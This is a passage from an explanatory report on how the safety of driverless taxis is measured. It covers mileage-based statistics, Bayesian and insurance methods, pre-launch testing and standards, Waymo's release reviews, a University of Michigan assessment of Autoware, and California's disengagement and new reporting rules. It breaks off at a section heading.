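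In February 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go announced that it had completed more than 118 million driverless miles, but Understanding AI points out that the Chinese government publishes no crash data to compare with that mileage. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) notes that companies other than Waymo release little or no mileage data and that no national rule requires them to.

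### The older argument about very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before there were robotaxis. The usual aviation target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate this by the 3/r rule, a single test rig would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, published papers concluding that testing alone could not establish reliability at that level.

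Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a clean record is weak evidence of future reliability. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t/(t + t), or one half.

Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could avoid lengthy testing by running several separately written programs and letting the majority overrule a faulty one. The calculated reliability of the combination is extremely high if the programs fail independently. But proving that they do takes just as much testing.

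Matching human drivers is a much easier target than the aviation target. At 25 miles per hour, the human rate of one death per 100 million miles equals one per 4 million hours of driving, and thousands of cars can accumulate those hours at the same time. But some developers aim to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and demonstrating that would take 30 billion miles without a death.

All these distances assume that each mile is an independent trial. But cars in one fleet share software and its flaws, so a fleet could drive for years before a shared flaw causes a hundred failures in an hour. In April 2026, Apollo Go's service in Wuhan appeared to shut down suddenly, leaving robotaxis stopped across the city, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

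*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption that test runs are independent. Salako and Zhao add a second unknown, the probability that a run fails given that the previous one failed, and work out what an assessor can still safely claim. For a taxi service, a million miles around the same few streets may therefore be much weaker evidence of reliability than a million varied miles.

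### Using evidence from before the road test

The 3/r rule assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. A member of Strigini's research group objected to this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on the System Safety mailing list, arguing that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that give some confidence in advance.

Bayesian statistics can include that confidence. An assessor starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it as the cars drive more miles. But nobody can honestly fill in a complete prior for something as rare as a death, and with so few deaths to learn from, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

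*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) offers a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes one limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers", and sets a lower limit on the possible death rate. The method then uses the prior that leads to the least favorable conclusion among all those that fit these statements.

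When there have been no deaths, that worst prior allows only two possibilities, that the car exactly meets its goal or that its death rate is just above the human rate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets its goal has odds of 9 to 1 in its favor and needs 19 to 1 to reach 95%. The odds have to grow by a factor of only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

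Someone who starts with even odds that a driverless taxi is reliable enough needs about 273 million miles to become 95% confident, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. Someone who is already 95% confident needs no road miles, so the argument is then about what justifies that confidence rather than about mileage.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement could come partly from a backup system that does something simple without machine learning, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify such a system by established methods. They would also look at how often similar systems with similar evidence had proved as good as their makers hoped. Both are reasonable sources, but that much confidence is a lot to get from them. A backup can't help much if the main software misreads a scene and the error goes undetected, and in Pony.ai's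 2021 crash a diagnostic function wrongly shut the system down.

Deaths greatly increase the miles required. With Waymo's two deaths, 90% initial confidence and the paper's floor of one death per quadrillion miles, the method requires about 3.3 billion miles to show a rate below 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles. The requirement is this high because, once there are deaths, the worst prior divides the probability between a car just above the human rate and one that is almost never in a fatal crash, and two deaths are very strong evidence against the second.

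The assumed minimum death rate is far too low for a count that includes every death, because even a perfectly driven car will sometimes be hit by someone else. Raising it to one death per 10 billion miles cuts the required distance to about 1 billion miles. Defensible assumptions can therefore change the answer threefold, so a company using this method should publish its assumptions.

### Whether old miles count after a change

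Waymo's cars and the places they drive have changed over the course of 271.3 million miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles the cars must drive after such a change. Suppose a company's cars have driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough for 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers there. The company now wants the same confidence for a second city or a new version of the software.

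| Confidence that the new city or version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of just 1% requires 19 million miles, more than twice what Waymo had driven in Atlanta by June 2026. The last row requires 170 million miles, more than the first city needed starting from zero. This is because the assessor had 90% confidence in the design goal for the first city, but for the second believes only that it is probably no worse than the first.

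Insurers face the same question when they price coverage for a robotaxi service in a city where it has never operated. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) analyzes 648 Waymo crashes, including minor ones, over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026. It uses credibility weights, an old insurance tool, to set how much to rely on a city's own record rather than the average for all cities. A weight of 1 means relying on the city's record alone.

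The method gave Phoenix's own crash rate, based on 47 million miles, a weight of 0.46, and Austin's, based on 7 million, a weight of 0.12. Phoenix had the most miles of the four cities, but its own rate still counted for less than the four-city average. Phoenix's rate was 2.9 crashes per million miles and the average was 5.6, so the blended estimate for Phoenix was 4.4.

Jang then forecast crash rates for three cities, treating each as if Waymo had no experience there and giving the most weight to data from the cities it most resembled. The 95% range for Denver ran from 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles, for Boston from 0.14 to 8.3, and for Miami from 0.05 to 11.3. The middle estimates, all near 1, are lower than the rate in any of the four cities used to make the forecasts, probably because the forecasting formula leaves out the effect of the software version. That effect raises the rate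 about sixfold for the version involved in nearly all the crashes. The width of the ranges is more useful than the middle estimates, with Miami's highest plausible rate more than 200 times its lowest.

It is also unclear whether borrowing data from similar cities works better than borrowing equally from all of them. Four cities were too few for Jang to tell, and Jang estimated that a proper test would need about twelve. Waymo operates in 15 but publishes mileage for only five areas. Jang's measure of similarity is based on road layouts, population and crashes by human drivers, so it may miss hazards specific to automated cars, such as trouble with construction zones.

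Jang treats each software release as a sudden change in the risk. Waymo pools all releases, arguing that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics and that researchers routinely pool different makers' versions of automatic emergency braking. Pooling is the right way to measure the service's record so far. It is weaker evidence about the current software, although more than half of the miles were driven after September 2025. If only the latest three months counted, 50 million miles without a death could support no stronger claim than a rate below 6 deaths per 100 million miles.

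Showing reliability takes far fewer miles for injuries than for deaths. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes in 50 million miles, roughly a quarter's driving for Waymo, which is plenty to show whether a new release is still safer than people. The same goes for a new vehicle. If Waymo's 300 or so Ojai vans drive as much as its other cars, they cover about 4 million miles a quarter, and human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over that distance. But at that fleet size, it would take nearly 20 years to show that the vans are no deadlier than human drivers, even with no deaths.

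Outsiders can't yet make the check for each software version. Waymo's downloadable data breaks down mileage by place but not by version. The federal crash reports that Jang used distinguish only three versions, and one of them accounts for about 99% of the crashes.

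## Testing before launch and building the safety case

A company can't determine from road miles before launch whether its driverless taxis are safe enough, so it tests the situations most likely to go wrong and uses the results to draw conclusions about ordinary driving.

### The tests, in order of use

Engineers begin with hazard analysis. They list the ways the car could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and decide how to prevent it. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* that Waymo's analysis covers hazards from the car's design (such as a blind spot between sensors), its driving (such as getting too close to people) and the running of the service (such as a stranger getting into the car).

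Hazard analysis can expose a bad design before anyone builds it, but it covers only the hazards that somebody thinks of. Road testing can reveal others. Before Waymo's cars went driverless in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, its staff reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each showing what could have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) report in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that the company's library of test scenarios did not cover 106 of them. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way that the library did not include.

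Next, engineers test individual components. They measure how far away a sensor detects a pedestrian, or cut the power to one computer and check that another takes over. These tests are precise and easy to repeat, but they can miss faults in how the parts work together. Researchers at the University of Michigan found such a fault in Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. In a simulated intersection, the car had a green light to turn left but stopped and blocked traffic, because its software predicted that a car on the cross street would drive through a red light. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* that the prediction software took no account of traffic lights. That software might have done well in a test of its own, and the fault appeared only when the whole system drove in traffic.

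Engineers replay logged drives by running new software on recordings of past trips. This covers far more miles than test cars could drive with each new release, and it reveals situations that the old version handled correctly and the new one doesn't. However, the other road users in a recording can't react to the new software. If it brakes earlier than the recorded car did, engineers need a model to predict how the driver behind would have reacted. If the model is wrong, they may find out only when the real cars get hit from behind more often than they predicted.

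Simulation lets engineers create dangers that the fleet has rarely met, such as a pedestrian jumping from the back of a parked truck, and repeat them at different speeds. Passing an easy scenario proves little. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car that approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive straight through. But a library made up only of emergencies would leave out ordinary driving. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behavior beforehand. If the simulator gets something wrong, such as the effect of glare on a camera, engineers will not find out until they repeat the scenario with a real car.

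Closed-track tests use a real car, with its own sensors and brakes, and mannequins and dummy vehicles that it can hit without hurting anyone. Each run takes time, so engineers can try only a small share of their scenarios, and they avoid the most dangerous speeds. A track may also lack features of the city, such as light rail, so problems with those features may not appear until the car reaches public roads.

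Road testing with a safety driver exposes the system to situations that nobody planned as tests. Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by late 2020, most of them with a trained operator in the driver's seat, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). When the safety driver takes over to correct a mistake, testers can't see what it would have led to, so Waymo simulates what would have happened. A fault can also remain after years of this testing, as Waymo's trouble with freeway construction closures showed.

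Driverless testing without the public shows whether the car can handle problems without a safety driver, how well remote assistants respond and how often a crew has to fetch the car. Employees who ride along are poor stand-ins for a drunk passenger or a child who opens a door into traffic. The 2022 edition of UL's safety standard, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, added a requirement that occupants always be able to get out safely on demand, which matters more when there is no driver to ask. Problems with how passengers behave or get out come to light through incident reports once the public is riding.

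### What the standards cover, and whether they bind anyone

Four standards cover most of this work.

| Standard | Subject | Current edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems | Second, 2018; third in draft |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without any fault | 2022 |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a vehicle with no human supervision | Third, 2023 |
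| ISO/TS 5083 | Design, testing and operation of Level 3 and Level 4 systems | First, April 2025; due for revision |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is exposed to the situation and whether the people involved could avoid the harm. The worse the rating, the more rigorous the engineering has to be. The last factor is a poor fit for a driverless taxi because nobody on board can steer away. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues note that the rating does not yet account for what the automated car itself could do to avoid the harm.

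ISO reviewed the software part of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), in 2024 and kept it unchanged. It is now working on a third edition and has scheduled a 12-week ballot on the draft of one part to start on October 14, 2026.

A taxi with no broken parts could still mistake a low sun for a green light. ISO 26262 does not cover this kind of hazard, because nothing has failed. It falls under ISO 21448, the standard for what engineers call the safety of the intended functionality. Engineers using it look for conditions that make a fault-free system behave dangerously, and try to reduce the number of dangerous situations they don't yet know about. They also have to state what level of risk is acceptable and what measured value would show that the system has reached it.

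The UL 4600 standard covers the safety case, the argument that connects the evidence. Koopman, who worked with UL on the first edition, described the standard as requirements and lessons learned that inform what goes into a safety case. It does not set a maximum crash rate. The third and most recent edition added self-driving trucks.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) combines these subjects into one process, from setting the acceptable risk to monitoring the cars in service. It includes an annex on artificial intelligence and an example of how to organize a robotaxi service. But it exempts systems already operating or in development when it appeared, and that exemption probably covers most robotaxis now on the road. ISO had already marked the document for revision by December 2025.

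None of the four is legally binding unless a law, permit or contract requires it. Estonia's national standards catalog, for instance, lists no directives or regulations connected with ISO/TS 5083. American federal law requires that vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, but it doesn't require robotaxi companies to follow any of these documents. California's new rules call for a safety case.

Other countries use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle before it goes on sale or into service. Under the United Nations approach described in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), the manufacturer submits its safety case to the authority, which decides whether the system meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer must demonstrate safety but usually doesn't have to follow a particular standard. Even when regulators name a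 standard procedure as an accepted way to comply, the manufacturer can use another method if it shows that the result is equally safe.

### A safety case for one left turn

An unprotected left turn crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. The driver has to judge the speed of approaching cars, choose a gap and watch for pedestrians on the street ahead. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) notes that engineers often present the safety argument for a maneuver like this in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links claims to their evidence and context. A table can also show these links.

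Suppose a company claims that its taxis make this turn without unreasonable risk in daylight and dry weather on streets with speed limits up to 45 mph. The figures below are invented.

| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi detects oncoming cars early enough | The turn takes 5 seconds, plus a 2-second margin. At 45 mph a car travels 462 feet in that time | Track tests in which the sensors reliably detected cars 500 feet away |
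| It chooses safe gaps | It waits unless every oncoming car it detects is at least 7 seconds away | 5,000 simulated turns without a collision |
| It yields to pedestrians | It does not start the turn until the crosswalk is clear | 300 track runs with mannequins |
| It copes with a fault during the turn | A backup computer finishes the turn | Tests in which engineers disabled the main computer |

A reviewer should reject this safety case, even though every claim has an argument and every argument has evidence, because it restricts the speed limit and assumes that drivers obey it. Sensors that reach 500 feet give seven seconds' warning only if the oncoming car is doing 49 mph or less. If the car is doing 60 mph, the taxi could start its turn with the car just out of range and clear the car's path only 0.7 seconds before the car arrived. At 70 mph, the car would arrive before the taxi was out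 of the way, unless one of them reacted.

Simulated turns won't show that a taxi's sensors detect speeding cars too late if the engineers simulated only traffic that obeys the speed limit. The company could fit longer-range sensors, or measure real speeds at each intersection and route the taxis around those where traffic is fast. It would then have to repeat the simulations with speeding drivers.

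The 5,000 simulated turns without a crash are also weaker evidence than they look. If they were a random sample of real turns, they would show with 95% confidence only that the taxi crashes less than once in about 1,700 turns. At that rate, a fleet making 10,000 such turns a day could have nearly six crashes a day. The company therefore needs to show that its simulated turns are much harder than ordinary ones, and by how much.

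### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo reviews its readiness before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). It outlined its methods in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) and has since published the 12 criteria it uses. Waymo said no other company had published its criteria in such detail, so little of what follows can be assumed to apply to Tesla, Zoox or Apollo Go.

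*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the criteria. Several concern how the car is likely to drive. Reviewers look at how well it avoids collisions, obeys traffic rules, behaves near pedestrians and cyclists, and handles situations that could cause severe injuries. They also look at how often it stops or gets stranded where it shouldn't. They predict its crash rate by combining real collisions with simulated ones based on near misses, and compare it with a human benchmark. Other criteria concern the engineering process, such as whether staff have finished the hazard analysis and dealt with known bugs.

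Each method has an owner, who writes a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board approves the targets before the review begins, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result. It can approve a release with conditions, such as excluding driving in dense fog, limiting the fleet's total mileage, allowing fewer miles in some cities than in others, or releasing the software to a few cars at a time.

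No criterion automatically blocks a release, although single events have stopped deployments in the past. Waymo's leaders weigh the 12 results together, because nobody has a formula for adding a cybersecurity weakness to a predicted crash rate. That is reasonable, but it leaves a lot to their judgment. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues give no target values, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. The difficulty extends beyond Waymo. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found no generally effective way to decide how much evidence is enough.

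Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe how Waymo tests one criterion, collision avoidance. Waymo simulates emergencies caused by other road users and compares its software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watching the danger, which no real person manages all the time. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, and it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. The model also has an advantage over real people because Waymo simulates it braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best result.

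For the launch in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo tested its software on more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. It started with its scenario library from suburban Chandler, Arizona, and looked for ways the new areas differed. They had eight to nine times as many pedestrians, and Waymo's cars were 50 times as likely to meet a crowd of more than 20 in San Francisco as in Chandler, so engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the road. Waymo sorted all the scenarios into 35 groups and gave the model a faster reaction time in the pedestrian and cyclist groups. The software had to match or beat the model in every group, on both collisions and serious injuries, and it did.

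The test is demanding but covers only a limited skill. It leaves out sensor failures and dangers that the taxi itself creates, which Waymo examines by other methods. It also doesn't count any further crash that an emergency maneuver causes, such as another vehicle hitting the taxi after it brakes hard for a cyclist.

The comparison also depends on how the taxi was driving before the danger appeared. One new release braked earlier and harder for pedestrians than the previous one, yet had more simulated collisions in one group of scenarios. Measured against the model, the release was only one collision worse, because the taxi's earlier braking also changed when the model began to react. Waymo judged the new behavior more cautious and did no further testing. Waymo may well have been right, but Koopman's objection about the Santa Monica school zone remains unanswered, because the benchmark changes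 with how the taxi approaches the danger.

### An outside test at the University of Michigan

Liu and colleagues designed an assessment that outsiders can run without knowing how a driving system works inside. They tried it on Autoware.Universe in a simulated copy of Michigan's test track, with a 30 mph limit, daylight and good weather.

One half of the assessment resembles a driver's license test and covers 14 skills, or "competencies". To test how the software responds when another car cuts in, the researchers calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake and compared this with how hard human drivers brake in recorded cut-ins. They concentrated on difficult cases but left out any that required harder braking than people had managed. The software drove each case three times and failed the skill if it collided even once.

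Autoware passed the tests for six of 14 skills, including stopping at traffic lights and yielding to pedestrians at crosswalks, and failed the other eight. It hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs and collided with oncoming vehicles that strayed into its lane in 71%. On the unprotected left turn it crashed in only seven of 273 runs (2.56%), so a tester who tried the turn ten times would most likely have seen no crash.

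The other half of the assessment estimates a crash rate. The car drives laps among simulated human drivers, who make dangerous moves far more often than real drivers do, and the researchers correct for this. If simulated drivers run red lights 1,000 times as often as real drivers, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This technique, called importance sampling, uses results from hard cases to estimate a crash rate on ordinary roads, which the 5,000 left turns did not provide.

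After about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, or one crash every 330 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate the researchers used, which was 3.00 per million miles. Autoware's real rate could be even higher, because the researchers gave it the true positions of everything around it instead of making it rely on sensors.

The assessment shows that outsiders can find serious faults without a developer's help. In one case, Autoware got stuck in a roundabout only when another vehicle edged in at a particular position, so a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed the fault. The developers corrected it after the researchers reported it.

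Liu and colleagues' study of Autoware provides no evidence about commercial robotaxis. At Autoware's crash rate, Waymo would have had more than 800,000 crashes in its 271.3 million rider-only miles. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems, and they used it because it is available to researchers. The version they tested may also be out of date, since an earlier version of the study appeared in May 2025.

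They did test one commercial product on the track, a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software. It passed all ten cases, which covered two skills at about 20 mph. Ten passes out of ten show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than 26%. The software was also Level 2 driver assistance, not the system in Tesla's driverless taxis. A researcher can buy a Tesla and test it on a track, but Waymo doesn't sell its cars, and nobody can run Waymo's software through thousands of simulated laps without the company's cooperation.

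### Testing the simulator

Waymo and the Michigan researchers both depend on simulators, whose errors can make a car look safer than it is. Before each new driverless operation, Waymo repeats about 70 simulated scenarios on a track with the same driving software. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and if, in most runs, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one, meaning that it slowed no sooner. Any errors should then make the driving software look worse than it is.

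That is a sensible rule, but 70 scenarios are about half a percent of the San Francisco set. The taxi also has to be able to hit its target harmlessly, so Waymo uses pedestrian and cyclist mannequins. The check therefore provides little evidence about the 52% of scenarios that involve other vehicles. Waymo also ran the full evaluation about ten times on the same software and found that a group's collision score rarely changed by more than 1.5%. The simulator is therefore consistent, but its results could still be wrong.

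The Michigan team checked its simulated traffic against crash records. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real 3.00, and the mix of crash types was similar to Ann Arbor's. A match like this is most convincing when the developers haven't tuned the simulator to the same records. Even then, it validates the simulated traffic, not the sensors of the car under test. The team couldn't check traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights because it had no real data on them.

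The best check on a simulator is to use it to predict a crash rate, launch, and compare the prediction with the actual rate. Waymo says it does this internally during each rollout. If companies gave regulators their predictions before launch, outsiders could judge the simulators too.

### Independent audit and self-assessment

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues acknowledge the concern that safety cases include only favorable evidence. Waymo has a team separate from its testing staff write the safety case, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This helps, but all of these people work for Waymo. The public can't check the safety case because Waymo has published its methods but not the document itself. Liu and colleagues similarly complain that Cruise and Aurora leave most of the detail out of their published accounts of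 testing.

In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case program. The auditors read Waymo's policies, checked that the company followed them and interviewed staff. They confirmed that the program met an international standard for safety arguments, ISO 15026-2, and the guidance of an industry consortium. They also audited remote assistance, with a site visit lasting several days.

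This is better than self-assessment, because outsiders confirmed that the process exists and that people use it. But Waymo's announcement doesn't describe the auditors rerunning simulations or judging whether the targets were strict enough. An audit of this kind might well have passed the left-turn case, because every claim in it had evidence and finding the gap required asking how fast people really drive on those streets.

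A type-approval authority can ask that question and refuse approval if the answer is poor, provided its engineers know what to look for. The Michigan researchers have the expertise and choose their own tests, but they have no access to commercial software. A regulator could combine its power to refuse approval with independent expertise by requiring a company to test its release candidate on scenarios that an outside team had written and kept secret until the day of the test.

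## Reading disengagement data

For about ten years, the best-known public record of self-driving tests was a count of how often a person had to take over. California required companies testing automated cars on its roads to file this count with the DMV every year. The final reports cover the 12 months to November 2025, and the state has since replaced them with other measures. People still quote the old figures, though, and most of the problems with those figures would affect any measure based on human intervention.

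### What companies had to report

The old rules counted a disengagement when the automated system stopped driving because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. In driverless test cars, a disengagement was a shutdown needed to protect any occupants, the vehicle or the public. Companies also had to report each car's monthly miles. For each disengagement, they had to state the type of road and who or what had started it, and explain in plain language what led to it.

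The DMV enforced the reporting duty at least once, suspending one company's testing permit for failing to file, according to CollisionWeek. But the reports had large gaps. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that they left out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and any system below Level 3. They also left out services running under a deployment permit, which include Waymo's paid rides. Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California for six years in a row (Goytia, *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*, 2026), so the reports contain nothing about its software.

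Journalists and campaigners divided each company's miles by its disengagements and ranked the results. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog was still using disengagements this way in 2026, when it said Nuro's data "isn't exactly a vote of confidence" in the robotaxi service the company is preparing with Uber and Lucid. The group pointed out that Nuro had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025, so its miles per disengagement fell from about 2,040 to about 650.

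Nuro's software may have become worse, but the company may also have moved to harder streets, started testing a less mature version or told its safety drivers to be more careful. The ratio doesn't show which of these happened.

### Why the ratio misleads

The DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Each company chose where to drive, and software has far fewer chances to make a mistake in a mile on an empty suburban road than in a mile downtown. Each company also judged for itself whether safety had required a takeover, so two companies could disagree about whether to report the same event.

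A company could also improve its ratio by telling safety drivers to intervene less. This is the worst flaw, because it rewards a company for making its tests more dangerous. A careful driver who takes over early adds a disengagement to the count that might have been avoided by waiting to see whether the car would recover.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each drive 100,000 test miles. On any given road, Birch's software makes twice as many dangerous errors as Alder's, meaning errors that would cause a crash if nobody took over. The safety drivers catch all of them. Alder tests mostly downtown, with drivers who take over whenever they feel uneasy, while Birch tests mostly in the suburbs, with drivers who wait until a crash looks likely.

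| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Miles downtown | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| Miles in the suburbs | 20,000 | 90,000 |
| Dangerous errors per 10,000 miles downtown | 5 | 10 |
| Dangerous errors per 10,000 miles in the suburbs | 1 | 2 |
| Takeovers that prevented a crash | 42 | 28 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 158 | 12 |
| Miles per disengagement | 500 | 2,500 |

If both companies removed their safety drivers and drove a million miles downtown, Birch would have about 1,000 crashes and Alder about 500, even though Birch's ratio is five times as good.

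Leaving out the precautionary takeovers would not fix the ranking. Alder would then have one disengagement every 2,400 miles and Birch one every 3,600, so Birch would still look better because of where it drove. A fair comparison needs miles and errors for each road type, and the old reports gave the road type only for disengagements.

Even if companies reported disengagements honestly and tested on identical roads, their disengagement rates would not be crash rates. Most takeovers don't prevent a crash, and the share that do varies with the drivers' instructions. The reports also cover software supervised by a person, often a new version that the company doesn't yet trust to drive alone. A company's driverless service may use older, better-tested software and avoid the roads where the test cars perform poorly.

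Disengagements are much more useful inside a company. If the routes and the drivers' instructions stay the same, a rising count after a software update is a good reason to look for a fault. Individual takeovers can also reveal situations that nobody had thought to test. Waymo found 106 simulated collisions outside its scenario library this way. In both uses, engineers can look at what happened in each disengagement, which a ranking leaves out.

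### What the filings did show

Researchers learned more from the descriptions than from the ratio. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found from early filings that safety drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to take control. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 37 feet in that time. Reaction times grew longer as drivers covered more miles, which the researchers took as a sign of growing trust in the system. This makes any trend in the data harder to interpret, because the number of takeovers could fall when the software improves or when safety drivers relax.

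Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, examined 5,328 disengagements over about 1.1 million miles between 2014 and 2016. They traced 64% of them to the machine-learning systems that perceive the road and decide what to do. Both findings are dated, since they describe prototypes from about a decade ago, and they rely on companies' own accounts of what went wrong.

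In the later reports, a growing share of test miles had no safety driver whose takeovers could be counted. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) counted 4.5 million test miles in the year to November 2024, 12% of them driverless. A year later the total was above 9 million, and the California State Assembly paper puts the driverless share at nearly half. Meanwhile, most robotaxi driving was no longer included in the reports. At its recent pace, Waymo's California service covers 9 million miles in about 25 days.

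Complaints about the data were already old by then. In *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, Hawkins described the 2020 release as a reminder of how few ways there were to measure the technology.

### What replaced the reports in April 2026

In April 2025, the California DMV initially proposed keeping disengagement reports and making them much more demanding. The draft would have required companies to report monthly, count any takeover that the test driver thought appropriate, give the software version and choose a cause from a detailed list. In driverless tests, companies would also have had to count cases in which remote staff stepped in to drive the car or bring it to a safe stop.

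The California DMV took written comments until June 9, 2025, and held a public hearing in San Francisco the next day. According to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, commenters objected that companies would have to spend time and money reporting routine takeovers unrelated to safety. They asked the department to collect data on system failures instead, and it agreed. After two more rounds of comments, the rules became final on April 28, 2026.

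California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department wanted data on actual failures, without cautious or routine interventions mixed in. The criticism is fair and would help a company like Alder. But the department also says the old rule covered any deactivation, when the rule's definition covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. The department's description fits the 2025 proposal better, so the burden that commenters objected to seems to have come largely from the proposal.

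California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* now requires test companies to report each time a safety driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The report must give the time, the cause and the location to within a few yards. Companies can no longer lower their counts by leaving out failures that a simulation predicted would have ended harmlessly.

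The new definition is also ambiguous, because a car with no broken parts and no software crash can still misjudge a gap in traffic, and it isn't clear that a takeover to prevent a collision in that case follows a "malfunction". The permitted causes include the actions of other road users, weather and construction, which suggests that the DMV wants the term read broadly. But companies will decide for themselves whether the system malfunctioned, just as they used to decide whether safety had required a takeover.

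The rules also require companies to report miles driven, immobilizations (stranded driverless cars) and hard braking. For each immobilization, they must state how long the car was stopped and whether others from the same fleet were stuck within 50 meters. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph), with deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

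Hard braking matters because a car that stops for no good reason may be hit from behind. The California State Assembly paper cites a study in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Federal investigators looked into inappropriate hard braking by Cruise's cars and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall. Companies must report what kind of object the car braked for, but they can answer "no recognized object". After industry objections, the DMV dropped a requirement to explain what caused each event and what the company did about it. The speed threshold also excludes many city streets, where robotaxis do much of their driving.

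What a company reports depends on the stage it has reached.

| Measure | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Driverless service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers after system failures | Monthly | None | None in practice |
| Immobilizations | None | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

The entry "none in practice" follows from California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*. Once a service is deployed, a system failure counts only if a person in the driver's seat took over, and a driverless taxi has nobody in that seat. If a sensor failed during a paid ride, and the car pulled over safely and later drove away by itself, the company would not have to include the event in these reports.

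California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) said that some rules applied immediately and others would follow. Monthly test reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect, which is August 26, 2026 if the count starts on the day of adoption. This seems to leave a gap for test cars between the last disengagement reports, which end in November 2025, and the first monthly reports. The first quarterly reports from deployed services cover July to September 2026.

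The new reports can't be used to rank companies either. They give the exact location of each failure but only the total miles for each car, so nobody can work out a failure rate for downtown streets. They also omit the software version, which the 2025 proposal would have required. That information would have let outsiders check whether a particular release caused more failures.

### The nearest equivalents for a driverless service

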